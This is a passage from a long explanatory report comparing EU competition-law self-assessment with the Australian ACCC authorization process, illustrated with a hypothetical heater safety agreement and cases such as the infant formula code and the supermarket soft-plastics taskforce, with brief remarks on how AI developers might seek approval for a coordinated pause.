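Outsiders objected to the group. Patent holders and the administrators of patent pools, which license many owners' patents as a package, had doubted for months that car makers needed it. ip fray pointed out that most of the industry already had licenses through one pool, Avanci, which had offered its 5G package for as little as $29 per car. It also disputed the market definition, saying the Commission had apparently looked at patent licensing across all industries, where the group seems small. If licensing to car makers is a separate market, the group's share of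 it is clearly above 15 percent. The heater makers' lawyer also had to choose how to define the market.

ip fray's harshest criticism was that the Commission was using competition law as industrial policy. Its evidence was that Teresa Ribera, the commissioner in charge of competition, had welcomed the letter partly because it could help European car makers compete. The site seems to side with the patent holders, but its criticism has some basis in the Notice, which allows the Commission to favor requests that serve its priorities.

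The law firm Steptoe was more positive. Its *Guidance in uncharted territory* describes the letter as a template for similar groups in other high-tech sectors. It also suggests that the Commission might include such groups in a revised block exemption for technology licensing, in which case future groups could proceed without asking the Commission first.

Paul Hastings' *Is coordination between competitors sustainable under EU antitrust law* refers to guidance letters on three sustainability-related arrangements, although the Commission issued two letters that day. Even three would be very few for more than twenty years of self-assessment.

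### The revision of Regulation 1/2003

The Commission has been preparing to revise Regulation 1/2003 but has shown little interest in changing how firms get guidance. Its consultation from July to October 2025 covered faster interim measures, new powers to preserve evidence and interview people, access to files, cooperation with national authorities, and the rights of complainants and other third parties, but not guidance letters.

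A complaint is the main way for an outsider to raise an agreement with the Commission. At present, the Commission must issue a formal decision if it rejects a formal complaint, and the complainant can challenge that decision in court. In June 2023, Olivier Guersent, then the head of the Commission's competition department, disclosed that it was considering abolishing formal complaints, though people could still have sent in informal tips. Brook, Cseres and Van Rompuy quote him as calling the system "unsatisfactory for everyone", since rejections took up a sizable part of the department's resources and complainants mostly got no answer in the end.

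The options in the 2025 consultation were milder. According to Paul, Weiss (2025), the Commission was considering whether to drop the requirement for formal rejection decisions and to give complainants and other third parties the same procedural rights. These changes might shorten investigations, but a customer with a well-founded suspicion would have less power to make the Commission explain why it had not acted.

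The people most affected were not well represented. Of the 82 stakeholders that made submissions, 29 were companies or business associations, 21 were national competition authorities and 17 were law firms or lawyers' associations. Only two were consumer organizations. Holmes (2025), in *EU antitrust procedural rules*, responded jointly with the environmental group ClientEarth. They addressed only the two topics they thought most relevant to small firms and civil society. One was the participation of complainants and third parties.

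Even a proposal that improved the complaints process would not have made agreements visible to outsiders, who can complain only about agreements they have already noticed.

The Commission planned to adopt its proposal in the third quarter of 2026. Bonini (2026), in *Competition*, reported in February that Ribera expected the analysis of options to last until September. Lawyers and officials were still discussing the revision at a conference in Brussels in June. Under the Commission's timetable, the Council would adopt the new rules in 2027 or 2028, after consulting the European Parliament. The existing rules on complaints and self-assessment continue to apply until then.

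### The argument over legal certainty

Supporters of self-assessment point out that most agreements are ordinary. The European Commission believes firms can reliably assess "the vast majority of cases". The heater makers can start fitting their switches without waiting for official approval. One assessment also covers the whole EU, because national competition law cannot prohibit an agreement that affects trade between member states if Article 101 permits it.

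Self-assessment also lets the Commission choose its cases. Under the old notification system, it spent much of its time on harmless agreements that firms had filed as a precaution, and a main purpose of Regulation 1/2003 was to let it focus on the most serious infringements. Between May 2004 and August 2024, it adopted 225 enforcement decisions under Articles 101 and 102, or about eleven a year, according to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024). That figure covers abuse of dominance as well as agreements.

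Critics complain that firms with an unusual agreement cannot know whether it is lawful until an authority or a court has ruled on it. Businesses that support the system also make this complaint. The International Chamber of Commerce's *Response to the European Commission Public Consultation* praises Regulation 1/2003 as "revolutionary" but asks the Commission to clarify certain areas to provide legal certainty. Ribera accepted part of the complaint when she announced the car makers' letter, saying that firms pursuing the EU's strategic goals "should not be held back by uncertainty".

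The two sides mostly have different agreements in mind. A lawyer can compare a joint purchasing plan with decades of cases, but a lawyer for an AI developer would find no EU decision on a coordinated pause and would have to predict how a court would apply "indispensable" to a safety threshold that nobody has yet reached. Given the same legal advice, a cautious developer might drop the idea while a bolder one might go ahead. Their choices would depend on their appetite for risk and have little to do with which agreement was more harmful.

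The claim that firms usually get the answer right is also hard to test. The 225 decisions show how often the Commission acted, but not how many harmful agreements went unnoticed or how many useful ones firms dropped on legal advice. For its evaluation of the regulation, the Commission ordered a study that included more than 250 interviews with outside and in-house lawyers. These lawyers know a great deal about how firms assess their agreements, but they were being asked about a system in which they make those assessments themselves.

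## How the Australian authorization process works

The five heater makers also sell in Australia. If their lawyers there decide that a private legal opinion gives too little protection to their agreement on the tip-over switch, one of the companies can apply to the ACCC for authorization.

The ACCC's *Guidelines for authorisation of conduct* (2018) set out the procedure. The ACCC has since made minor amendments, and Australian Competition Law lists a version from January 2026.

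### Preparing the application

The ACCC encourages firms to talk to it before they apply, and offers to review a draft application. Officials can explain which issues an application should cover. They will not suggest arguments or predict the result, according to the ACCC's *Guidelines for Authorisation of Conduct (non-merger)* (2017), the consultation draft of the present guidelines.

Outsiders take no part in these talks. If the heater makers mentioned the October launch date and an official looked alarmed, the companies could drop it. The official would have caught a collusive side effect, but there would be no record of it, and nobody else would learn that they had agreed on the date.

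A new application costs A$7,500, and replacing an existing authorization with a new one costs A$2,500. The ACCC can waive the fee in cases of hardship. Preparing the evidence can cost far more, and *Discretion and Public Benefit in a Regulatory Agency* (Nagarajan, 2013) reports that non-profit organizations have complained about this expense. A large heater company or an AI developer could easily afford both.

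The 2017 draft requires applicants to describe the conduct clearly and completely, including how it is likely to operate in practice, why they want it and for how long. They must also provide information about the market and set out the likely harm and benefit to the public. Finally, they must give contact details for people whom the conduct may directly affect, so the heater makers would have to name some of the retailers who could object.

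To explain how the agreement will operate in practice, the lawyer would have to ask the engineers when the new heaters will go on sale, and a truthful answer would reveal the launch date. Somebody at the company must also sign a declaration that the application is true, correct and complete, and the draft includes a warning that giving the ACCC false or misleading information is a serious criminal offense. A European firm that assesses its own agreement does not sign such a declaration. Still, the Australian lawyer depends on what the engineers report as much as the European firm's lawyer does.

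The ACCC has five business days to check that the application is valid.

### The public register and confidential information

The ACCC then puts the application on its public register, and later adds the submissions and its own decisions. It doesn't have to publish everything. Applicants can ask it to withhold any information they supply, and so can interested parties, according to the ACCC's *Guidelines for excluding confidential information from the public register*, which date from February 2026. An applicant makes such a claim in several steps:

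1. It prepares a confidential version of the application, with the sensitive passages clearly marked, and a public version without them.
2. It gives reasons for the claim. The ACCC's *Application for minor variation form* (2026), which firms use to make small changes to an authorization, requires applicants to substantiate every claim.
3. The ACCC decides whether to accept the claim. The public version must still contain enough information for the public to comment on the application.
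4. The ACCC publishes the public version and uses both versions in its assessment.

Outsiders cannot correct information that the ACCC withholds. If the heater makers claimed that the switch would add four dollars to the cost of a heater, and the ACCC kept that figure confidential, a supplier who sold the same switch for one dollar could not point out the error, so the ACCC's staff would have to find it themselves.

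Companies normally keep launch dates secret, so the heater makers could plausibly ask the ACCC to withhold theirs. A retailer reading the register would then see the switch but not its date. The ACCC would still see that all five competitors knew a date the public did not, which ought to make it suspicious. Confidentiality therefore hides a collusive side effect from outsiders but not from the regulator, provided the firms disclosed the relevant information.

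Opponents can use the same rule. At a 2004 conference on a joint venture between Qantas and British Airways, which Nagarajan attended, a commissioner agreed to keep confidential some information provided by Virgin, a competitor of the two airlines. A retailer that depends on the five heater makers for its stock might speak more freely if its comments were confidential, although the makers would then find it harder to respond to them.

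### Submissions and interim authorization

The ACCC next asks for views, usually by contacting competitors, customers, suppliers, government bodies and consumer groups, and sometimes by advertising in newspapers and trade journals. Anyone else can find the application on the register. The ACCC can also request particular information from any person, according to the statutory text in Australian Competition Law's *Competition and Consumer Act 2010 (Cth) Section 90*. For example, it might ask a retailer when it expects the new heaters to arrive.

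The ACCC must consider every submission that arrives by its deadline, but it can ignore late ones. Officials also telephone people, hold meetings and visit sites. Since 2006 they have systematically published short notes of their meetings, with the date, attendees and topics discussed.

Screen Producers Australia, which represents makers of film and television programs, applied in December 2025 for permission to bargain collectively with streaming services and broadcasters. Its members wanted to negotiate model terms for licensing their programs. The ACCC published this provisional timetable:

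| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| December 19, 2025 | The producers lodge their applications |
| December 23, 2025 | Public consultation opens |
| January 27, 2026 | Submissions close |
| Early February 2026 | The producers respond to the issues raised |
| March 2026 | The ACCC issues its draft decision |
| March to April 2026 | Consultation on the draft, with a conference if anyone requests one |
| April or May 2026 | The ACCC issues its final decision |

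Interested parties had five weeks to respond, but the period began two days before Christmas and ran through the Australian summer holidays. A streaming service with a legal department could probably respond in that time, but a volunteer at a consumer group might not see the notice until the period was nearly over.

The producers also requested interim authorization, which temporarily protects conduct while the ACCC assesses the application. The ACCC sought comments on this request along with the main application, and planned to decide the request in March.

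Interim authorization helps when delay would do harm. The ACCC has granted it urgently so that manufacturers could cooperate over supplies of AdBlue, a fluid that many diesel engines need. But it also lets an agreement begin before the public review ends. If the heater makers obtained it in the second month and a retailer raised the October date in the fourth, the makers might already have been withholding the safer heaters for weeks by the time the ACCC learned of the date.

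### Draft decision and conference

Before it decides, the ACCC must publish a draft determination that states whether it intends to grant authorization, on what conditions, and why. Objectors can then respond to the ACCC's reasoning as well as the applicant's.

Interested parties have to comment quickly on a draft. When the ACCC (2026) proposed to let the members of Countrywide Australasia, a group of independent food distributors, bargain collectively with suppliers, it issued the draft on March 4 and asked for submissions by March 20.

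The applicant or an interested party can also ask for a conference, where everyone can put their views directly to a commissioner. Virgin requested the one Nagarajan attended in 2004, which lasted more than four hours. The commissioner brought two officials and an aviation consultant, who asked about air routes, market shares and hypothetical situations. Virgin suggested alternatives, including conditions the ACCC could impose. The companies' lawyers attended but gave no presentations. A representative of a South African airline, which had made no submission, told Nagarajan he had found the meeting informative and would report back to others in the industry.

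This kind of meeting could help officials find information that no document mentions. For example, an official could ask the heater engineers, in front of retailers, when each company expected to launch. But Nagarajan notes that the ACCC holds conferences only when interests are diverse and that some are perfunctory.

Applicants can withdraw at any time before the final decision. In 2022 the drug companies Juno, Celgene and Natco did so after the ACCC proposed to refuse authorization for the settlement of a patent dispute. Withdrawal spares the applicant a formal refusal, but competitors and customers have already learned from the draft decision what worried the regulator. Australian Competition Law reports that the ACCC had also proposed at this stage not to approve the collective bargaining in the Screen Producers case.

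### The six-month limit

The six months run from the day the ACCC receives the application. The ACCC can extend this period only if it has already prepared a draft decision and the applicant agrees. If it misses the deadline, the law treats the application as granted. When the same section still covered mergers, most merger applications were treated as refused if the ACCC missed the deadline.

The rule protects applicants from delays by the ACCC, but it also means the ACCC could accidentally approve a cartel by missing the deadline. To avoid this, the ACCC may hurriedly refuse an application if the applicant won't agree to an extension.

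The six-month limit for a decision excludes the time from the first request for a conference until a week after the conference ends, so an objector who received the draft can delay the decision a little by requesting a conference. An objector could use this to obstruct a competitor, but the exclusion also keeps an applicant from benefiting when a conference takes up the ACCC's time.

### The final decision and review by the Tribunal

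The ACCC gives written reasons for its final decision, and an authorization usually takes effect 21 days later. During those 21 days, the applicant or anyone else with a sufficient interest can ask the Australian Competition Tribunal to review the decision. If anyone does, the authorization does not take effect on the usual date.

The Tribunal can review the ACCC's decisions and reverse them. In 2020 the ACCC allowed mining companies to bargain collectively with the Port of Newcastle, which ships their coal, but the Tribunal later revoked the authorization. A powerful objector can therefore defeat an agreement the ACCC has approved, though few retailers would pay for such a case over a heater's launch date.

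### The Google and Epic settlement

A recent technology case shows how an application can change while people are commenting on it. Epic Games, which makes Fortnite and runs its own app store, had sued Google in Australia over how Google ran its Android app store. In November 2025, the two companies applied for authorization of a settlement. Under the terms described in ITIF's *Comments to the Australian Competition & Consumer Commission Regarding Google and Epic* (2026), Google would make it easy to install other companies' app stores, let developers direct users to other ways of paying, and cap its service fees on new installs at 9 or 20 percent, depending on the transaction.

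ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, supported the application in January 2026. But Digital Policy Alert's *Competition and Consumer Commission granted interim authorisation to Google and Epic Games* (2026) reports that the application on which the ACCC later granted interim authorization related to a March 3 settlement. People who commented in January had probably read earlier terms.

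The ACCC granted the interim authorization on June 23 and published its draft decision in July. It reasoned that the settlement would increase competition in app distribution and payment processing and reduce fees for many developers (Maguire, 2026, *ACCC says Epic-Google settlement would promote competition in Australia*). Submissions closed on August 7. The Association for Competitive Technology, a trade group, submitted its *ACT Comments to ACCC re Google v Epic Games Settlement Authorisation* (2026) that day.

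The ACCC then authorized parts of the settlement until September 30, 2032, according to Australian Competition Law's *ACCC authorises aspects of Google / Epic Games settlement*. It had proposed the same end date in the draft, so the last round of submissions did not change the authorization's length.

### When submissions have changed a decision

Nagarajan describes older cases in which submissions clearly mattered. In 1984 Australia's commercial television stations sought authorization for their rules for policing their own advertising. Three consumer groups objected that the industry did not always apply the rules as intended, that no outsider checked its work, and that the public knew too little about the system. One of them, the Australian Consumers Association, had surveyed 902 commercials to support its case.

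The Trade Practices Commission, as the regulator was then called, took the criticism seriously even though it was not sure that all of it was fair. It reasoned that self-regulation so close to consumers "needs community confidence rather than opposition". At the conference, consumer groups said that viewers had no adequate way to complain about an advertisement. The stations replied that two public bodies already handled complaints. Those bodies responded, the parties reached a consensus, and the Commission changed its proposed conditions.

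Consumer groups had less success in a 1976 newspaper case, in which one group argued that the industry's codes of conduct should go further than the law required. The Commission rejected the argument, though it called this "a natural attitude for a consumer body" and said it was useful to have it expressed publicly.

Applicants can also use the second round to get conditions they dislike removed. In 2003 the ACCC proposed three conditions on a code of conduct for drug companies. One would have required the companies to disclose details of the educational meetings they organized or sponsored, which their association, Medicines Australia, would have published on its website. The association accepted the other two conditions but gave ten reasons against this one, including that disclosure would reveal confidential information and burden its staff, and that patients mostly did not know who made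 their medicine. The consultation persuaded the ACCC to drop the condition, which left the public with less information about the industry than the ACCC had proposed.

All of these people commented on what they could read in the application or the draft. None of them revealed a secret understanding between the applicants, which a retailer would have to do in the heater case.

### Who takes part

To study how the authorization process had changed, Nagarajan examined 244 decisions and interviewed 19 people who had been involved in it. The decisions came from seven years between 1976 and 2010, with 35 from each year except 2008, which had 34. Nagarajan chose years that followed important policy changes, so they are not a random sample, but for most of them the study covers over 80 percent of all decisions.

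Over time, businesses and their associations took part much more often. Industry groups made submissions in 8 of the 35 cases from 1976, 12 of those from 1984, and 26 out of 35 by 2003 and 2006. Nagarajan also found many more submissions from individual companies than in the 1970s, when some firms resented having to deal with the regulator. In one early case, timber producers who wanted approval for a recommended price list refused to supply more information because they had neither the time nor the money.

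Consumer groups and other non-industry organizations took part less often. They had some influence in six of the 1976 cases, when the government was helping to fund them. Nagarajan found that they took part in only one case from 1984, after funding cuts. Across the samples for 1984, 1998, 2003 and 2006, they took part in 17 of 140 cases, or about one in eight.

In 12 of the 17 cases in which they took part, the ACCC responded to some of their concerns by imposing conditions. However, it granted authorization in every case after 1976 in which they participated. The study cannot show how many of the conditions the ACCC would have imposed without their submissions, and Nagarajan had to judge for herself how much influence a submission had.

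ACCC staff said in interviews that they sometimes relied on consumer groups to bring problems to their attention, but few groups took part. The groups attributed this to complicated applications, short deadlines and too few staff. One representative feared that officials dismissed their concerns because they "do not speak the right language in order to get taken seriously". Another wanted the ACCC to slow the process down and present the information in a form that ordinary people could understand. A slower process would suit consumer groups better than it would suit applicants, who want an answer within six months.

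Retailers and suppliers are the most likely to hear about a common launch date, and fortunately businesses are better represented than consumers in the consultation. A consumer group would have to infer the date from the public documents, while a retailer may have it in an email from a sales representative. But to report it, the retailer must know that an application exists, see why the date matters, and be willing to annoy five suppliers.

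Newer evidence suggests that many businesses have never heard of the process. UN Global Compact Network Australia's *2024 UNGCNA submission to ACCC draft sustainability guide* (2024) reports that only half of the participants in a consultation about sustainability work had previously known about authorization. Almost all had heard somebody raise concerns about competition law in connection with that work. The participants had an interest in cooperation between companies, so awareness among ordinary retailers may be lower. The figure does not directly measure how often businesses make submissions.

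### The 2026 Act on exceptional circumstances

Parliament created the faster route for emergencies while war in the Middle East was affecting fuel prices. The government told the Senate that the ordinary process was "burdensome and slow". The ACCC had already used interim authorizations in emergencies, including an urgent one that March (Gilbert + Tobin, *ACCC gains fast track exemption and authorisation powers in exceptional circumstances*, 2026).

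Australian Competition Law's *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Responding to Exceptional Circumstances) Act 2026* (2026) reproduces the rules for emergencies. The Act does not change the ordinary timetable.

A minister must first declare that exceptional circumstances are causing, or are likely to cause, significant harm to the Australian economy or consumers, unless a national emergency has been declared under an older law. The minister's declaration can last up to six months, and the minister can extend it repeatedly by up to three months at a time. Parliament can overturn it.

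Firms can then ask the ACCC to authorize conduct that would help with the emergency. The ACCC must consider the likely benefit and harm to the public, but it need not publish a draft, invite submissions or hold a conference. Unlike an ordinary authorization, this kind can also protect past conduct, as far back as April 1, 2026.

The ACCC must give written reasons and enter them in a separate register, but it can wait until seven business days after the declaration ends. The authorization ends no later than the declaration, so customers may first read about an agreement between their suppliers after its authorization has expired.

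The Act contains some safeguards. The ACCC can attach conditions, including a requirement that firms get its approval before taking particular steps. It can revoke an authorization at any time if the conduct no longer helps or the firms supplied false information, and the revocation takes effect on the next business day. These powers depend on the ACCC finding out what the firms are doing.

The ACCC can also exempt a whole category of conduct, so that firms need not apply individually. Its first class exemption for "exceptional circumstances" addresses disruptions to global supply chains (Australian Competition Law, *ACCC issues first 'exceptional circumstances' class exemption*, 2026) and runs from June 23 to December 22, 2026.

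As of October 2026, the authorization cases listed by Australian Competition Law included no AI safety agreement, but the list is not the full register. AI developers that wanted to pause could use the ordinary procedure, which would make their plan public. If a dangerous model threatened serious economic harm, a minister might instead declare an emergency, and the ACCC could then approve the pause without telling the public until it was over.

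## What the Australian regulator weighs, and how approvals are limited

Once retailers, suppliers and campaign groups have had their say, the ACCC has to decide whether the heater makers' agreement passes a legal test. Section 90(7) of the Competition and Consumer Act, in Australian Competition Law's edition, forbids the ACCC to authorize conduct unless it is satisfied of at least one of these things:

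1. The conduct would not substantially lessen competition, and is not likely to.
2. The conduct would benefit the public, or probably would, and the benefit would outweigh the detriment to the public.
3. A national emergency declaration is in force, the conduct would help with the emergency, and the benefit to the public would outweigh the detriment.

The second test is whether the conduct has a net public benefit. Outside an emergency, competitors who want to fix prices or limit output have to pass this test, because section 90(8) makes the first test unavailable for cartel conduct. The same applies to secondary boycotts, in which people act together to stop a business from dealing with somebody else, and to resale price maintenance, in which a supplier stops retailers from charging less than a set price.

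### Why a harmless cartel still needs a benefit

Section 90(8) requires applicants to show that their agreement benefits the public, even if it does little harm to competition. The builders who agreed at the pub to raise their hourly rates could probably show that they had done little harm, because a city has hundreds of builders and a customer can call another one. But they could not show that the public gains anything from the higher rates. If doing little harm were enough, small cartels like theirs could qualify for authorization.

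The heater makers are in a better position because they can point to the fires that the switch would prevent. They can't rely on a small market share either, since their promise to stop selling heaters without the switch limits output.

Until 2017 the ACCC applied different tests to different kinds of conduct. For a cartel provision, it weighed the public benefit against the detriment "constituted by any lessening of competition". It now weighs the benefit against detriment of any kind. For example, if the heater makers chose a tilt switch containing mercury, as older ones often did, the pollution from discarded heaters would count against their agreement, although it has nothing to do with competition.

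The applicant bears the burden of proof, so the ACCC must refuse authorization if it remains in doubt, even if it has not found that the agreement would do more harm than good. The ACCC's *Draft Determination* (2023) on a supermarket recycling scheme describes the power to authorize as discretionary, so the ACCC could in principle also refuse an agreement that passes the test.

### Comparing two futures

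The ACCC predicts what would happen with and without the agreement, and counts only the differences between the two. It therefore doesn't count a benefit that would occur anyway. The ACCC's *Merger assessment guidelines* use the same comparison.

Suppose two of the five heater makers were going to fit the switch anyway because their insurers had demanded it. The agreement's benefit is then only the fires that the other three companies' switches prevent. The common launch date is purely a detriment, because one maker would have launched in June without the agreement.

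The regulator has to guess what would happen without the agreement, though, and the applicants know the most about that. The heater makers have an incentive to claim that none of them would have acted alone. A retailer who had already seen a delivery schedule for June could contradict them.

The Tribunal interprets "benefit" broadly. In *Queensland Co-operative Milling Association* (1976), a merger case, it took the term to cover anything of value to the community generally, including economic efficiency. In *Qantas Airways* (2004), it accepted that savings kept by companies can count, though with less weight than gains that reach the wider community.

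The Tribunal has since explained what evidence it expects, in a case about ANZ's purchase of Suncorp's bank. Mallesons' *Same same but different* summarizes the principles. Applicants should define a benefit with some precision, but they need not quantify it if a number would be no more enlightening than words. Their estimates should be robust and commercially realistic. The Tribunal gives appropriate weight to future benefits that the firms could not achieve in a less anti-competitive way.

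That last principle partly serves the same purpose as the EU's indispensability condition. But Australian law has no separate rule that every restriction must be indispensable, so a very large benefit could outweigh a small, unnecessary restriction. The heater makers might then get their October date approved along with the switch.

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) can approve less than the firms asked for. It did so in October 2023 with the manufacturers of AdBlue, a diesel engine fluid, according to its joint *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024) with the Australian Energy Regulator. The manufacturers had described their cooperation in broad terms, which the ACCC thought left too much room for harm. It authorized them for four years to cooperate only to secure supplies of the fluid and its key ingredient, urea, and only under government oversight.

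Unlike Article 101(3) in the EU, the Australian test does not require that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits. The ACCC could approve an agreement that left heater buyers slightly worse off if it prevented enough fires in their neighbors' houses. This would help AI developers seeking approval for a pause, since a pause would mostly protect people who buy nothing from them.

### Conditions, expiry and revocation

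Because a first review rests on predictions, the ACCC limits its approvals in ways that let it look again.

The ACCC can attach conditions to an authorization, which may change the agreement or require the firms to report on it. Firms that break a condition can lose their protection from cartel law. In 2003, Medicines Australia, the drug companies' association, persuaded the ACCC not to impose a disclosure condition. The association was later the applicant in *Re Medicines Australia* (2007), a leading Tribunal decision on the ACCC's discretion to impose conditions.

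Because authorizations expire, firms that want to continue their agreement must apply again and show that it benefits the public. The ACCC can then examine how the agreement has worked over the past few years, which gives advance review some of the advantages of ex post control. For example, a retailer who suspected nothing when the heater makers first applied might have noticed after three winters that their new models always arrived in the same week.

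Frequent renewals burden both companies and campaign groups. A company that must reapply every year pays legal fees each time, and it may not want to build a recycling plant when its permission lasts only 12 months. Campaign groups with few staff also have to write their submissions again.

To renew an authorization, the ACCC revokes the old one and substitutes a new one. The six-month deadline does not apply to these cases, and the ACCC often grants interim authorization so the firms can carry on while it decides. A doubtful agreement can therefore continue for months after its authorization was due to expire.

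The ACCC can also revoke an authorization early, after consulting, if the firms obtained it with false or misleading information, if they broke a condition, or if circumstances have materially changed. Revocation would be the natural response if the heater makers had concealed a launch date, but the ACCC would first have to learn of the date.

### The infant formula agreement

In 1992, manufacturers and importers of infant formula in Australia agreed not to advertise formula for babies up to 12 months old. Their code, the MAIF Agreement, was part of Australia's response to a World Health Organization code that protects breastfeeding. They needed authorization because they were competitors agreeing not to compete for parents' attention.

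The early authorizations may have had no end date, since Nestlé later asked the ACCC to add a limit of eight to ten years. When the code came up for renewal in 2015, Smith (2015), in *ANU response to ACCC draft determination on MAIF agreement*, objected to a ten-year term, arguing that it would make an unsatisfactory scheme look legitimate and discourage Parliament from passing something better. She also thought the code did too little about toddler formula, whose marketing in effect promoted infant formula.

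Other interested parties proposed authorization terms of between two and ten years, according to the ACCC's *Agreement to restrict advertising of infant formula*. The ACCC chose five years. The Infant Nutrition Council, which represents most of the manufacturers and importers, began the next renewal with its *Application for revocation of a non merger authorisation* (2020), which dates the five-year authorization from July 15, 2016.

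By then toddler milk had become the ACCC's main concern as well. In its 2021 draft, the ACCC noted that the companies sold it in almost the same packaging as infant formula and numbered the products in stages as parts of one line. A parent who saw an advertisement for the toddler milk would easily recognize the infant formula. According to Baby Milk Action's *Consultation on the Australian voluntary self-regulatory agreement (MAIF)*, the ACCC considered imposing a condition about this and discussed it at a conference in April 2021.

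In July 2021 the ACCC renewed the authorization for three years, and the companies remained free to advertise toddler milk. The ACCC's *Restrictions on marketing of infant formula reauthorised* calls the decision "finely balanced". The ACCC was also unhappy that complaints about advertising took too long and that the public could not see how they were handled. It suggested that the health department cover these issues in a review planned for later that year. It also warned that the risk of the harm outweighing the benefit would grow if the agreement ran longer than three years.

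The Council applied for another five. The ACCC's public register gives most of the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 25, 2024 | The Infant Nutrition Council applies for renewal without conditions |
| April 11, 2024 | The health department publishes its independent review |
| August 14, 2024 | The ACCC grants interim authorization, 17 days before the old one expires |
| September 20, 2024 | The ACCC proposes to refuse |
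| October 17, 2024 | The health department tells the ACCC that the government plans mandatory controls |
| October 28, 2024 | The ACCC holds a conference |
| February 6, 2025 | The ACCC refuses |
| February 28, 2025 | The agreement ends |

The independent review found that voluntary self-regulation was no longer fit for purpose and recommended a mandatory code. The ACCC was consulting when the review came out, so it gave interested parties more time to respond to the review, according to the ACCC's *Marketing in Australia of infant formula agreement to continue pending review*. Nestlé and Danone's Australian company made submissions, as did the Australian Medical Association, a church, breastfeeding groups and many individuals.

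The ACCC doubted that the code still protected breastfeeding, though it did not question the value of breastfeeding itself. Companies could choose not to sign the code, which covered too few products and could not keep up with digital marketing. The ACCC gave social media algorithms and posts by influencers as examples of what the code missed.

Many of the complaints made to the code's own committee fell into these gaps. The committee resolved 25 complaints in 2024–25, according to the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Annual Report on MAIF Agreement complaints for 2024-25* (2025). Thirteen concerned marketing that the code did not cover, including five about companies that had not signed it, four about retailers and two about toddler milk. The committee upheld 11 of the 12 complaints it could rule on, so signatories were also breaking the code fairly regularly.

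The ACCC then decided the case by comparing the likely futures with and without the agreement. According to Supermarket News' *ACCC Denies Industry Code On Marketing Infant Formula*, it thought the benefits the Council claimed were either unlikely to arise or likely to arise with or without the agreement. It weighed these against a modest detriment. *Australia regulator denies authorisation for infant formula advertising code* (Vishnu Priya N, 2025) quotes the ACCC's concern about competitors "policing one another's marketing". The ACCC also expected higher barriers to entry, presumably because a new brand that cannot advertise has trouble reaching parents.

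Anyone who read the code in 1992 could have seen this detriment, since the code stopped competitors from advertising. The ACCC changed its mind mostly because the benefit had shrunk, and it might never have reviewed the code again if the authorization had no end date. But even with repeated reviews, the ACCC took almost ten years to act on the problem with toddler products that Smith had pointed out in 2015.

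The refusal also left a gap, because the government expected its mandatory controls to take about two years. The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Review of marketing of infant formula by retailers* (2026) confirms that no code was operating in the meantime. The Council had asked for renewal partly to avoid this. Breastfeeding groups told the ACCC not to authorize the code even temporarily, though one could reasonably think that a code with loopholes was better than none for two years. Baby Milk Action's *Latest statement on MAIF* reports that the ACCC told interested parties they could apply to the Tribunal by February 27 if they were dissatisfied. The agreement ended on February 28.

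New Zealand's regulator had reached the opposite result 14 months earlier. In December 2023 it authorized similar restrictions for the same trade association, after finding no significant change in the industry since its previous reviews (Scoop, *Commission Authorises The Restrictions On The Advertising And Marketing Of Infant Formula*). The New Zealand decision came before the Australian review, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the two regulators weighed much the same promised benefit against much the same harm and disagreed, so an applicant cannot be sure how a regulator will decide.

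### The soft plastics taskforce

The supermarkets' recycling arrangement began as an emergency response. Coles and Woolworths customers had been returning shopping bags and food wrappers to stores for a program called REDcycle. In November 2022 REDcycle suspended the program, leaving large stockpiles of plastic, and the stores stopped collecting.

Coles applied on November 16 for itself, Woolworths and Aldi, which wanted to work on the problem together through a Soft Plastics Taskforce. The ACCC granted interim authorization, with conditions, nine days later. A government department chaired the taskforce. The supermarkets took over the stockpiles in February 2023, a day before REDcycle was declared insolvent, according to the ACCC's *Cooperation to continue on soft plastics recycling after REDcycle collapse*. The ACCC proposed in March to authorize the cooperation for 12 months and issued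 its *Determination* (2023) on June 30.

The ACCC had good reason to want conditions. The three chains compete for the same shoppers, and their staff would now be meeting regularly. A conversation about which stores could collect plastic might turn into one about which stores they planned to open or close. The chains had to send the ACCC quarterly progress reports and the minutes of every taskforce meeting, and to end all their arrangements as soon as the authorization expired or the ACCC revoked it.

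Supermarket News' *Supermarkets Authorised To Cooperate With Soft Plastics Recycling* reports that the ACCC would publish the taskforce's reports and minutes on the public register, where suppliers and recyclers could also read them. A reviewer who had the minutes of the heater engineers' meetings might have found the launch date in them.

The participants write the minutes themselves, and if they know that a regulator will read them, they can discuss sensitive subjects outside the meeting. The condition probably works best against side effects that nobody recognizes as a problem, such as the heater engineers' shared date, because nobody has a reason to leave them out. It also makes a deliberate cartel riskier, since a member who later confesses can point to what the minutes left out.

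The progress reports also let the ACCC check whether the public is getting the benefit that justified the approval. According to the ACCC, by mid-2024 the supermarkets were still working through the stockpiles, and their trial of new in-store collections covered 12 stores in Melbourne.

The supermarkets applied for renewal on June 24, 2024. The ACCC granted interim authorization in July, again with reporting conditions. In October the supermarkets changed the description of the conduct and asked for more time. On February 27, 2025, the ACCC approved the new version until July 31, 2026. Its deputy chair, Mick Keogh, said he expected the supermarkets to keep prioritizing the stockpiles to prevent further delays.

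Some interested parties proposed conditions requiring the supermarkets to help find a long-term solution. Convenience World's *Major supermarkets to continue cooperation on soft plastics recycling* reports that the ACCC considered these conditions outside the scope of the application because a permanent scheme would probably need its own authorization.

Three weeks later, Soft Plastic Stewardship Australia, whose first members were the three supermarkets, Nestlé, Mars and the food company McCormick, applied to run a national recycling scheme and charge its participants a levy, which they could pass on in their prices. This was a much larger restriction than three supermarkets clearing a warehouse, because it would give competing manufacturers a common cost. The taskforce's authorization covered only specified conduct for a limited time, so the companies had to submit the larger plan for separate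 public consultation.

Councils, recyclers and environmental groups made submissions. In August 2025 the ACCC proposed to approve the scheme for eight years with conditions. A campaign group, Zero Waste Victoria, asked for a conference, which took place in Sydney in September. The applicant then supplied modeling of how the levy would affect the cost of various items. The ACCC granted the authorization on November 12, 2025, and it runs until December 4, 2033.

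Eight years is much longer than the 12 months proposed for the taskforce. Companies building a recycling system need some certainty, but a side effect that appeared in the second year could continue for another six unless the conditions revealed it or somebody complained.

### How often the ACCC refuses

Published figures give only a rough idea of how often applications fail. The ACCC assessed 26 non-merger applications in 2023–24, according to the ACCC and AER. Their report highlights three approvals with conditions and one refusal, but these four decisions are a selection and don't show the overall refusal rate.

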